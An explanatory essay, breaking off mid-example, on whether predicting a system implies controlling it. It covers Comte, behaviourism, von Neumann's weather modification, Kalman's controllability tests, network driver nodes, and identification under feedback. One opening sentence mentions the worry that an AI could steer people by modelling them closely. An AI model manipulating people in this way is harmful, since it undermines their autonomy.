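# Does predicting a system imply being able to control it?

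## What would it mean for prediction to imply control?

Predicting a system means working out what it will do, and controlling it means making it do what one chooses. People often infer that they can control what they can predict, and this inference has a long history in the philosophy of science, psychology and meteorology. It also underlies a more recent worry that an AI could steer people if it modelled them closely.

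Inferring control from prediction needs care, because either can exist without the other. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the minute decades ahead, but nobody can delay one by even a second. A thermostat keeps a living room near 20 degrees by switching the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without representing what the temperature will be an hour from now.

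### Terms

A *system* is whatever part of the world someone wants to predict or control. A shower will do as an example. Its *state* consists of the quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, fix how it will develop. For the shower, the state includes the temperature of the water at the head and also that of the water still in the pipe, which will arrive in a few seconds whatever anyone does now. (People who scald themselves, turn the tap back too far and then freeze have forgotten the pipe.) An *input* is a quantity that the would-be controller sets, here the position of the tap. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not set, such as a neighbour running a bath. In symbols,

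x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) ),

where x is the state, u the input, w the disturbance, and f the rule that turns them into the next state. The labels depend on who is trying to do the controlling, since the neighbour's bath tap is an input for the neighbour.

A *passive prediction* is a forecast of what will happen if the forecaster does not intervene. For example, someone might predict that the water will run cold at seven, when the whole building gets up. An *action-conditional prediction* is a forecast of what will happen for each action the forecaster might take: the water will run cold if they leave the tap alone, stay warm if they give it a quarter-turn, and scald if they give it a half-turn. A passive prediction covers only the case of doing nothing, so a person can get it right while knowing nothing about what the other actions would do.

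Tide tables are a good example. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, recount how Lord Kelvin and George Darwin found that ten or twenty regular oscillations, fitted to a port's past water levels, predict its future levels well. A captain can use the fitted numbers to decide when to sail, but they don't show how a new breakwater would change the water level behind it.

*Control* is the ability to bring a system reliably to whichever state one chooses from a range of states. Someone who can set a shower to any temperature from cool to hot, and keep it there when the neighbours start using water, controls the shower. *Steering* is weaker and only requires shifting the probabilities of outcomes in a chosen direction. Someone who posts a note in the lobby asking residents to run their baths after eight steers the shower if the note makes cold mornings rarer. Preventing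 even one cold morning a year counts, so it is much easier to show that a prediction helps someone steer than that it gives them control.

### The philosopher's definition and the engineer's

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. He needed this definition to separate control from determinism. If the past fixes everything a person does, someone with enough information could in principle predict it all, but it does not follow that anyone controls the person. The past does not control the person either, because it has no wants and so has no preferred state to drive the person into.

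Engineers work with a related property. They call a system *controllable* if, for any two of its states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second. Unlike control in Dennett's sense, controllability depends on the system alone. It doesn't depend on what anyone wants or, more importantly, on whether anyone knows the right inputs. A combination lock is controllable because some series of turns will open it from any starting position. A stranger without the combination can't open it at will, and so doesn't control it in Dennett's sense, but can still predict that it will stay shut if left alone.

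Dennett's phrase "normal range" also matters, because anyone who claims control of a system has to specify which states the claim covers. A rider controls a horse without being able to make it fly, and an engineer reaches the same result by leaving flight out of the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, controls a herd as a collective without directing each sheep at every moment. The shepherd can choose which field the herd goes to, but not necessarily where a particular ewe stands within it.

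The word "reliably" matters because one success might be luck. *The contours of control*, a philosophical paper on skilled action, measures an agent's control by its success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which it might have tried to carry out the same intention. This fits the engineer's concern with disturbances. A bather who gets the water temperature right only when the building is empty has less control than one who also manages it when other residents are using water.

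### Three theses

The strongest version of the inference, the bare thesis, holds that being able to predict a system is enough to control it. Eclipses refute this, because astronomers can predict them without being able to control them.

The more modest conditional thesis is that prediction suffices for control when certain further conditions hold. Some input must affect the state one cares about strongly enough. The prediction must cover what would happen under the available actions, as well as what would happen without intervention. Somebody must also find the right action while there is still time to take it. Hardly anyone would deny that prediction gives control once enough conditions are in place, so what matters is how demanding they are. The bare thesis is a fair rule of thumb if the conditions hold nearly everywhere except in astronomical systems, but a bad guide if they seldom hold.

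The converse thesis holds that control requires prediction. The obvious objection is that a thermostat controls temperature without predicting anything, though not everyone accepts that description.

People often use evidence for one of these theses as evidence for another. For example, engineers who land rockets rely on very good models of how a rocket moves. This gives some support to the converse thesis, that control implies prediction, but it does not show that a good model would let anyone land a rocket whose engine had failed.

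The answer can also depend on how control is defined. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) treats prediction, observation and control in one mathematical framework, in which a "device" has a setting and a yes-or-no output. The device controls a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question of a given kind about that quantity and for either answer, some setting makes that answer true and makes the device's output agree with it. Control therefore implies a form of inference, but only because the definition requires the output to agree. The paper uses "semi-control" for forcing the outcome without that requirement. On this account, the thermostat's owner could say that the converse thesis is true of control and false of semi-control, and the dispute would be partly about words. The framework also implies that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each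 other.

### From Comte to von Neumann

The slogan's best-known early form comes from Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who founded positivism. Harriet Martineau's English version of his lectures, *Positive Philosophy*, puts it as "From Science comes Prevision: from Prevision comes Action." Comte's argument is closer to the claim that control requires prediction, although the slogan sounds like the converse. He wrote that people can set phenomena to modify one another to human advantage only by knowing their laws and so foreseeing them. His argument also assumes some means of intervening, because he thought our direct power over things was extremely weak and expected results only where people could set one natural agent to work upon another.

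Comte also argued that social events are foreseeable only because fixed laws limit what political action can do. If legislators could disturb the course of events whenever they liked, no science could forecast it. This counts against the slogan, because it makes predictability depend on a lack of control, at least by anyone the forecast leaves out.

In his 1913 manifesto for behaviourism, John B. Watson named the prediction and control of behaviour as psychology's theoretical goal. B. F. Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), set out to predict and control the behaviour of the individual organism. The two aims fit together for Skinner because he looked for the causes of behaviour in the organism's surroundings and history, among things an experimenter can change, such as when food arrives. A forecast of a pigeon's pecking based on its feeding schedule is action-conditional, since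 the experimenter sets the schedule. A forecast based on the pigeon's age might be just as accurate, but nobody could use it to change the pecking.

The most ambitious attempt to turn prediction into control concerned the weather. At the end of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton, where they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible, according to AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*. In 1950 his group made the first digital weather forecast, on the early computer ENIAC. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) notes that the funding application for that work listed weather modification among its possible results. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled the message of a talk von Neumann gave around that time: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording is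 Dyson's, according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*. The idea is that a small push to an unstable process grows into a large effect, so a small push at the right moment should be enough to control it.

Von Neumann's own argument, in the 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, is more careful than the slogan. He argued that the means of changing the climate already existed. For example, a microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over ice would make it absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways. The main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, and von Neumann thought science was rapidly approaching the point where it could. This is the conditional thesis, with action-conditional prediction as the one missing part. Fleming (2012), in *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?*, reads the essay as a change of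 mind and a warning against climate control. The essay does warn about whether anyone *should* control the climate, but von Neumann still thought people could, and expected intervention within a few decades.

By the early 1970s the US government was spending more than twenty million dollars a year on weather modification research, according to AIP, but large field trials of cloud seeding had never produced convincing results. The government cut the budget dramatically between 1972 and 1975. One participant observed in 1974 that natural processes were acting at the same time as the seeding, perhaps indistinguishably from it, and with the same or the opposite effect. So a passive forecast matters even to someone who wants to intervene, because an experimenter cannot tell what the seeding added without knowing how much rain the cloud would have dropped anyway.

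Gammaitoni and Vulpiani put the failure of von Neumann's hope down to chaos, which they think von Neumann left out of account. In a chaotic system a small error in the starting state grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ measures how fast neighbouring states move apart. A forecast with starting error δ therefore stays within a tolerance Δ only up to a time of about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, halving the starting error adds only a fixed amount, (ln 2)/λ, to the useful life of the forecast. If Dyson remembered the talk correctly, von Neumann had thought about instability and saw it as a source of leverage. Instability does provide leverage, but the growth that magnifies a deliberate push also magnifies every error in the forecast.

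Researchers are still looking for ways to control the weather. A national programme in Japan aims to find ways of reducing heavy rainfall by 2050 (*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, 2026). *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) argues that the atmosphere's sensitivity could make control very efficient, but it criticises most earlier simulations for taking one uncontrolled model run as the truth and comparing a controlled run with it over a longer period than anyone can forecast the real atmosphere. That gives the experimenter a perfect forecast, which no one facing a real cyclone will have.

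### The umbrella and the rain dance

The weather project did produce better forecasts, which people use every day even though they cannot change the weather. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Prediction Policy Problems*, using two imaginary decision-makers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds, must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and needs to know only how likely rain is.

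Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the decision, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The effect on the payoff of changing the decision has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision, with the outcome held fixed. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so evaluating it requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a pure prediction problem because umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the problem is purely causal. Most real decisions require both prediction and causal inference.

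Kleinberg and colleagues studied a decision that depends on predicting something it does not affect: whether to replace a patient's hip or knee, given the patient's risk of dying soon from other causes. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is wasted on a patient who will die within the year. Using the insurance records of American Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010, they trained a statistical model on 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4 per cent of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth whom the model rated most at risk. In their simulation, giving those high-risk patients' operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirect 158 million dollars. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have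 caused some of them, and the decision would then have affected the outcome they were predicting.

The forecast in this example gives nobody control over who dies, but it improves control over who has a painful operation without benefiting from it. Similarly, the commuter cannot stop the rain but can choose to arrive dry. Even that choice depends on the commuter already knowing that umbrellas keep rain off. The formula assumes this causal knowledge by treating the payoff function as known.

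## Which systems can be forecast exactly and still not be moved?

Eclipses prove that a predictable system can be beyond anyone's control, but they give little idea of how often this happens elsewhere. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design autopilots and industrial plants, gives exact answers for models of this kind:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a column of n numbers. The matrix A is an n-by-n table of weights that set how much each of those numbers contributes to each number in the next state. The inputs are u(t), and B holds the weights that set how much they contribute to the next state. The output y(t) is what the instruments show, and C holds the weights that set how much each number in the state contributes to it. Engineers call such models *linear* because the next state and the output are weighted sums.

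Anyone who knows A, B, C and the present state can use repeated multiplication to forecast the output for every possible sequence of inputs, which is a complete action-conditional prediction. (Learning A and B from data is a separate problem.) The model also leaves out disturbances, so if control still fails, forecast error is not the cause.

### The tea and the greenhouse

Imagine a greenhouse with a heater that can also cool, and a mug of tea on a table outside. Let x₁ be the temperature of the greenhouse and x₂ that of the tea, both in degrees above the outdoor air. In each ten-minute step the greenhouse keeps nine-tenths of its extra warmth and the tea keeps half. The heater acts only on the greenhouse, and the only thermometer is in the tea. So A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), which gives

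x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₂(t).

Tea that starts 40 degrees above the air is 20 degrees above it after one step, 10 after two and 5 after three. One reading is enough to forecast all the later ones exactly, whatever the gardener does with the heater, because the heater doesn't affect them. This is a stronger counterexample to the bare thesis than an eclipse, because it shows that even perfect knowledge of what one's actions would do gives no control over something they don't affect. The gardener can bring the greenhouse to any temperature, but the thermometer will never show that temperature.

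The heater can't affect the tea, so a forecaster can ignore the gardener's plans. This makes the tea easier to forecast than the greenhouse, where a forecast is only as good as the forecaster's guess about what the gardener will do.

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives an electrical circuit with the same structure. A voltage source feeds a coil and a capacitor, matched so that the circuit has a constant resistance. The voltage drives the sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but that sum has no effect on the current. The current is affected by the difference between flux and charge, which the voltage can't change and which dies away by itself. Once it has died away, an engineer measuring at the terminals could not tell the circuit from a plain resistor.

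### Two tests

To test whether a system is controllable, start at x(0) = 0 and follow the inputs through:

x(1) = B u(0)

x(2) = AB u(0) + B u(1)

x(3) = A²B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2)

Each input enters through B, and A then reshapes its effect at every later step. After n steps the state is a weighted sum of the columns of

[ B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B ],

with the inputs as the weights. The controller chooses the inputs freely, and so can reach every state if and only if these columns point in n independent directions. In the language of matrices, the *rank* must be n. Waiting longer doesn't help if the rank is lower, because Aⁿ is itself a weighted sum of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so AⁿB adds no new direction.

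Starting from another state makes no difference either. Without input, the system would reach Aⁿx(0), and the controller has to supply the difference between that and the target. Aⁿx(0) is a passive prediction, but it is used only to calculate that difference. In the greenhouse example, B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.9, 0) point in the same direction, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2 and the system fails the test.

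A system is observable if someone can work out its state from the inputs and the measured outputs. With the inputs at zero, successive readings are C x(0), CA x(0), CA² x(0) and so on. Other inputs add known amounts, which the observer can subtract. The readings give equations for the n unknown numbers in x(0), which have a single solution if and only if the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. The thermometer in the tea gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). Both rows start with zero, so no number of readings will reveal the greenhouse's temperature.

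Transposing A (swapping its rows and columns) and replacing B with the transpose of C turns the test for observability into the test for controllability. Engineers call this *duality*, and it lets them turn any theorem about one property into a theorem about the other. But duality links the observability of one system to the controllability of a different system, in which every influence runs the other way, so it doesn't imply that people can move whatever they can measure. The tea on its own, for example, is observable from a single reading but completely uncontrollable.

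### Four parts

Kalman proved that every linear system splits into at most four parts (the *Kalman decomposition*), according to whether the inputs can move each part and whether that part affects the output.

| | Affects the output | Does not affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs can move it** | The greenhouse, if it had its own thermometer | The greenhouse as it is |
| **Inputs cannot move it** | The tea | A second mug, with no thermometer in it |

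The parts need not be separate objects. In Kalman's circuit they are the sum and the difference of two physical quantities. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gave another example, in which two identical systems receive the same input and each obeys dx/dt = −x + u. Each is controllable by itself. Their difference, however, obeys

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂),

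which doesn't contain u, so it shrinks at its own pace whatever the controller does. A landlord who heats two identical flats from a single dial is in this position. The landlord can make both flats warmer, but can't make one of them warmer than the other.

Gilbert showed that feedback cannot change how the uncontrollable part of a system behaves, because that behavior depends only on the part's initial state and on disturbances.

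The part of a system that is both controllable and observable alone determines how the output responds to the inputs. Kalman's main theorem is that if a system starts at rest, experiments that record only its inputs and outputs reveal this part and nothing else. The other parts can still make the system fail. Kalman described an analogue computer, which solves equations with electrical signals, where one unstable part of the simulation never affects the output. Noise sets off a growing signal in that part, but the output keeps matching the forecast until the signal exceeds the computer's working range and the machine fails. So a long run of exact forecasts doesn't prove that the forecaster knows the system's whole state.

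### The cost of a weak influence

Kalman's tests give a yes or a no, and a tiny change in the system can switch the answer. Suppose someone leaves the greenhouse door ajar, so that a hundredth of its extra warmth reaches the tea at each step:

x₂(t+1) = 0.01 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t).

Now AB = (0.9, 0.01), which no longer points the same way as B. The rank is 2 and the system is controllable.

Suppose the greenhouse and the tea both start at air temperature. The gardener wants the tea one degree warmer after two steps, with the greenhouse back at its starting temperature, so the system must go from (0, 0) to (0, 1). After two steps the tea is at 0.01 u(0), so u(0) must be 100. Without a second input, the greenhouse would still be 90 degrees too warm, so u(1) must be −90. If control effort is the sum of the squared inputs, the total is 100² + 90² = 18,100. Warming the greenhouse by one degree while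 leaving the tea unchanged, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), takes inputs of 0 and 1, for a total effort of 1.

The *controllability Gramian* gives such costs for every target at once. For a journey of t steps it is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᵗ⁻¹B)(Aᵗ⁻¹B)ᵀ,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The lowest possible cost of getting from zero to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. For two steps in the greenhouse, W has the rows (1.81, 0.009) and (0.009, 0.0001), and its inverse has the rows (1, −90) and (−90, 18,100), with the two costs on the diagonal. The states that the gardener can reach at a cost of 1 or less fill an ellipse. As the lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* (2001) explain, its half-axes are the square roots of W's eigenvalues, the factors by which W stretches space along its main directions. Here the ellipse is about 181 times as long as it is wide. The system is controllable in every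 direction, but in one of them only just.

Giving the gardener unlimited time reduces the effort a little, but reaching (0, 1) still takes a sum of squared inputs of at least about 2,270. A cap on the size of the input is a stricter limit. If the heater can change the greenhouse by at most one degree per step, the greenhouse never gets more than 10 degrees above the air, and the tea, starting at air temperature, never gets more than 0.2 degrees above it. No amount of time is then enough to reach (0, 1), even though the system passes Kalman's test.

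The same 0.2 degrees also limits the error of a forecaster who doesn't know about the greenhouse and assumes that the tea simply cools, as long as the greenhouse starts at the temperature of the air. So the weakness of the link makes the tea both hard to control and easy to forecast.

Weak links also make accurate measurement harder, as duality would suggest. With the door ajar, the greenhouse's temperature slightly affects the tea's, so an observer can calculate the greenhouse's initial temperature from two readings of the tea as x₁(0) = 100 (y(1) − 0.5 y(0)). But an error of a hundredth of a degree in the second reading causes an error of one degree in the estimate.

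The energy needed to control a system can grow very quickly with its size. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) gives a controllable network of n nodes in which the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian is 2^(−2n+2), so reaching the hardest state at unit distance takes an input energy of 4^(n−1). A chain in which each node passes half its value to the next, with an input only at the first node, behaves this way. The energy is about 262,000 for ten nodes and about 275 billion for twenty. Extra time doesn't help, because the effect of each input leaves the chain after n steps.

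Eclipses are only nearly uncontrollable, because people can affect the solar system slightly. A spacecraft that leaves for another planet pushes the Earth a little the other way, but far too weakly to shift an eclipse noticeably. Exact uncontrollability is rare because it requires some weight in the system to be exactly zero or two parts to match perfectly. Near-uncontrollability is much more common, and for anyone with limited resources it has the same practical effect.

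### How many nodes must someone drive?

Controlling a large network, such as a food web or a power grid, also requires knowing how many separate inputs are needed. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) address this question in *Controllability of complex networks*. They open by calling the ability to control a system the ultimate proof of understanding it. That standard is too strict, since astronomers understand eclipses but cannot control them.

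Their model is linear, with one number for each node and one entry in A for each link. Nobody knows the strengths of most links in real networks, so they relied on a theorem from 1974. If any choice of non-zero strengths makes a network controllable, then almost every choice does, and the network is *structurally controllable*. The problem then depends only on which links exist. To solve it, they find a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. Each node that none of these links points to needs its own input, and Liu and colleagues call it a *driver node*.

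In a chain, every link belongs to the matching, so only the top node needs an input. In a star, where one hub points to three leaves, the matching can hold only one link, so the hub and two of the leaves need inputs. An input to the hub alone isn't enough because, as with the landlord's two flats, leaves that respond only to the hub move in fixed proportion to one another.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. In four gene-regulation networks, from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, between 75 and 97 per cent of the nodes were driver nodes, compared with about a third in the Texas power grid. A network of 77 people within a manufacturing firm needed only one. Several social networks had low figures, so the researchers suggested that a few individuals could in principle control the whole system. Driver nodes tended not to be the hubs. Their number depended mostly on how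 many links each node had. When the researchers rewired a network at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of driver nodes barely changed. When they rewired one of the yeast networks without that restriction, the share of driver nodes fell from 96.5 to 8.3 per cent.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, accepted the mathematics but objected to an assumption. In the 2011 model, a node without a link to itself keeps its value for ever unless another node changes it. Real nodes rarely do that: proteins degrade, and neurons go back to their resting activity. Cowan and colleagues gave each node i its own rate of decay by adding a term −pᵢxᵢ to its equation. In the wiring diagram this term is a link from the node to itself, and all these self-links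 together make a maximum matching. No node is left over, so one input is enough for the whole network, whatever the rest of the wiring looks like. (The input may have to connect to several nodes, so that every other node lies downstream of it.)

One input can set many nodes independently if its timing varies. Suppose one tap fills two leaky tanks. Water added early has mostly drained from the fast-leaking tank but is still in the slow one, while water added late is in both. Someone can therefore set the two levels separately by choosing when to pour, but only if the tanks leak at different rates.

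Cowan and colleagues called their own result "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and did not conclude from it that gene networks are easy to control. They took it as a sign that researchers were asking the wrong question. They argued that, since nearly every linear system is controllable in the strict sense, it is more useful to ask whether a system is *almost uncontrollable*. For example, if two nodes share an input and both keep exactly 0.50 of their value at each step, no sequence of inputs can take them from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If one keeps 0.50 and the other 0.51, two steps are enough, but the inputs are 100 and −50, and their squares sum to 12,500. The number of separate inputs needed falls from two to one, although in practice hardly anything has changed.

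They also pointed out that reaching a state is different from staying there. With the greenhouse door ajar, once the gardener reaches (0, 1), the tea loses half its extra warmth at the next step, whatever the heater does. Keeping the tea one degree above the air would require holding the greenhouse at 50 degrees, with a constant input of 5. A controller can't hold more quantities at chosen values than it has independent inputs, so with one heater the gardener can hold either the tea or the greenhouse at a chosen temperature, but not both.

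Cowan and colleagues seem to be right on their central point, that the number of driver nodes depends as much on what the modeller assumes about each node as on the network. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) also supports this. In its model, which places activity on the links instead of the nodes, gene-regulation networks are particularly easy to control. Driver nodes may still be useful for comparing parts of one network. Vinayagam, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Controllability analysis of the directed human protein interaction network identifies disease genes*, sorted 6,339 human proteins by whether the network needs more or fewer driver nodes without them, and used the result to look for disease genes and drug targets.

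Biologists had a different complaint about the figure for gene networks. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, noted that experimenters had turned one type of mammalian cell into another by boosting one to five genes out of about 30,000. In a reply published alongside, Liu and colleagues said that reprogramming only moves a cell from one of its stable types to another, whereas full control means being able to set every gene's activity independently. In the star network, an input to the hub alone can't change the leaves relative to one another, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants them all switched on. Liu and colleagues also conceded that the maps were very incomplete, and estimated that ten times as many links would reduce the share of driver nodes from 80 to about 11 per cent.

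This exchange supports defining control, as Dennett does, only over a system's normal range of states. Most combinations of gene activity never occur in any cell, and no doctor would want them. Someone who only needs to choose between a skin cell and a nerve cell may need very few inputs, even if full control is hopeless.

### Systems that are not linear

Most real systems are nonlinear, but much of this still applies to them. Close to a resting point, a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one. If that linear approximation passes Kalman's test, inputs can take the real system between any two states near the resting point. As in a linear system, if neither the inputs nor anything they affect appears in the equation for some quantity, the inputs cannot change it, however complicated the equation is.

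Failing the test, however, proves less than it does for a linear system. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, mention a star with one input at the hub:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = a x₁, dx₃/dt = b x₁³.

Near zero the cube is negligible, so in the linear approximation x₃ never moves. But the controller can move it by holding x₁ at 2 for one second and then at −1 for two seconds, switching almost instantly. The effects on x₂ cancel, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, while x₃ moves by 6b, since 8 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 6. If the link were linear, x₃ would have stayed in fixed proportion to x₂. The nonlinearity lets the controller change x₃ with no net change in x₂, and Liu and colleagues likewise expected nonlinear effects to reduce the number of driver nodes.

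The input sizes calculated from the linear model are also less reliable. On its way from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the greenhouse system passes through (100, 0), which is a hundred times further from the start than the target is. Such detours are the general rule, according to work by Sun and Motter reviewed in *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (2017), and computer calculations of the inputs can fail when the Gramian is very lopsided. A linear model that is accurate near the start and the target may be badly wrong in between. A real greenhouse would not follow the same simple rule at 100 degrees above the outdoor air, so inputs of 100 and −90 might well miss the target.

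Large nonlinear networks have no general test for controllability as simple as Kalman's. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that work on continuous nonlinear networks had covered only very simple ones with a few nodes, such as groups of three model neurons. Symmetry affected control in these groups, as it does for the two flats. When the outer two neurons were mirror images of each other, an input to the middle one did not give control of the group. But a group with rotational symmetry lost no controllability, so symmetry alone doesn't determine whether a network can be controlled.

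In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) studied networks whose nodes are either on or off, including models of the yeast cell cycle and of how flowers arrange their organs. They compared the control points predicted from the wiring alone with those that controlled the models once they included the rules by which nodes switch. Methods based on wiring sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the number of control points needed, and they also identified the wrong ones.

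## Does a model learned by watching say what would happen if one acted?

The greenhouse calculations treated the matrices A and B as known. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from records of a system's inputs and outputs, a task called *system identification*. Lotfi Zadeh introduced the term in 1956, according to Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification*. A model estimated this way can forecast well and still be badly wrong about how the inputs affect the system. How the inputs were chosen often matters more than how long the record is.

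### Inputs that vary enough

Take a system with one input and one output, where the output is also the whole state:

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t).

Here e(t) is random noise. The usual method is to pick the a and b that give the smallest sum of squared forecast errors over the record. Only one pair does so if

Σy² · Σu² − (Σyu)² ≠ 0,

where the sums run over the record. The left-hand side is zero if u was always the same multiple of y, or if one of them never left zero. In either case many pairs fit equally well. Two inputs that always move together cause the same trouble. Someone who always turns the hot and cold taps by the same amount learns what the two do jointly, but not what each does alone.

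In most systems earlier inputs matter too, as with the water still in the shower's pipe, so the input must also differ from its own past. This can be checked with a table of K rows, where the first row lists the inputs and each later row is the same list shifted by one more step. The input is *persistently exciting of order K* if no row is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input fails at order 2 because the two rows are identical. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 also fails, because shifting it only flips the signs. The sequence 1, 0, 0, 1 passes at order 2, since its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

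*Willems' fundamental lemma* makes the requirement exact for controllable linear systems without noise. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026), an input of order L + n is always enough to reveal every input-output sequence of length L that a system with n state variables can produce, while an order below L is never enough. For one state variable and sequences of two steps, this guarantee requires order 3, which takes a record of at least five inputs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that plan directly from such a record, without first estimating A and B.

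Watching can be enough, because it makes no difference who chose the inputs. A record of a child idly turning a tap back and forth is as useful as one's own experiment. But most people turn taps for a reason, and that can make a record of their actions misleading about what would happen if one acted.

### When a controller sets the inputs

Suppose the system above runs under the rule u(t) = −0.7 y(t), so that the controller pushes against whatever the output has just done. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

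y(t+1) = (a − 0.7b) y(t) + e(t).

The bracket is 0.5 if a = 1.2 and b = 1, and also if a = 0.15 and b = −0.5. The two systems produce the same records and forecasts, but they behave differently under any other rule.

| | a = 1.2, b = 1 | a = 0.15, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Under u = −0.7y** | y halves at each step | y halves at each step |
| **With no input** | y grows by a fifth at each step | y almost vanishes in two steps |
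| **Under u = 0.3y** | y grows by half at each step | y goes to zero in one step |

The table leaves out the noise. Its last row shows how an engineer could choose the wrong controller. Someone who trusted the second pair would choose u = 0.3y as the ideal controller, but if the first pair were the true one, the output would diverge faster than with no controller.

These two candidates are among infinitely many. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows that under a rule u = −fy, adding any number γ to b and fγ to a leaves the forecasts unchanged. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the 0.5 but cannot determine a and b separately.

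Such records are common. Enqvist lists the reasons in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*: some systems are unstable and can't safely run without a controller, stopping a factory's production for an experiment may be too expensive, and some systems have feedback built in. Good control also produces poor data. Someone keeping a shower at 38 degrees turns the tap whenever a neighbour draws hot water. The record shows the tap moving a lot while the temperature hardly changes, so a careless analyst might conclude that the tap doesn't affect the temperature.

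One way to tell the two systems apart is to add an outside signal v(t) to the rule, so that u(t) = −0.7 y(t) + v(t). The output then follows y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + b v(t) + e(t), and the engineer can estimate b from the output's response to v. Another is to switch to a second rule for part of the time. Under u = −0.4y, the first system multiplies the output by 0.8 at each step and the second by 0.35. Pelckmans shows that any two different values of f are enough, because they give two equations for two unknowns.

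Sometimes the existing control rule is complicated enough to make the system identifiable without an outside signal. If the controller reacts to the previous reading instead of the current one, so that u(t) = −0.7 y(t−1), then a multiplies the latest output and b multiplies the one before, so the two can be estimated separately from the record. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which a system with fixed, noise-free linear feedback is identifiable without any outside signal. The electrical loads in *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) met a condition of this kind. They could not have been identified with constant feedback and no outside disturbance.

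Under feedback, the input depends on past noise, so some methods wrongly attribute effects of the noise to the input, even when the data are informative. In Enqvist's example, a model fitted to 10,000 samples gave a biased estimate because it described the noise too simply, although its structure for the system was right. A richer description of the noise removed the bias.

Probing can also interfere with control. In a simulation in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a controller steers a robot towards a target while a random signal disturbs it to aid learning. The stronger the signal, the further the robot strays from its intended path.

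### Seeing and doing

Feedback is one case of a wider problem, which is that people's reasons for acting are often themselves connected to the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes *seeing* from *doing*. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The first is enough for a passive prediction, but an action-conditional prediction needs the second.

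*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. All of them survive with the drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. Among the other patients, nobody survives with the drug, and 30 per cent survive without it. Doctors tend to prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this example only resistant patients have.

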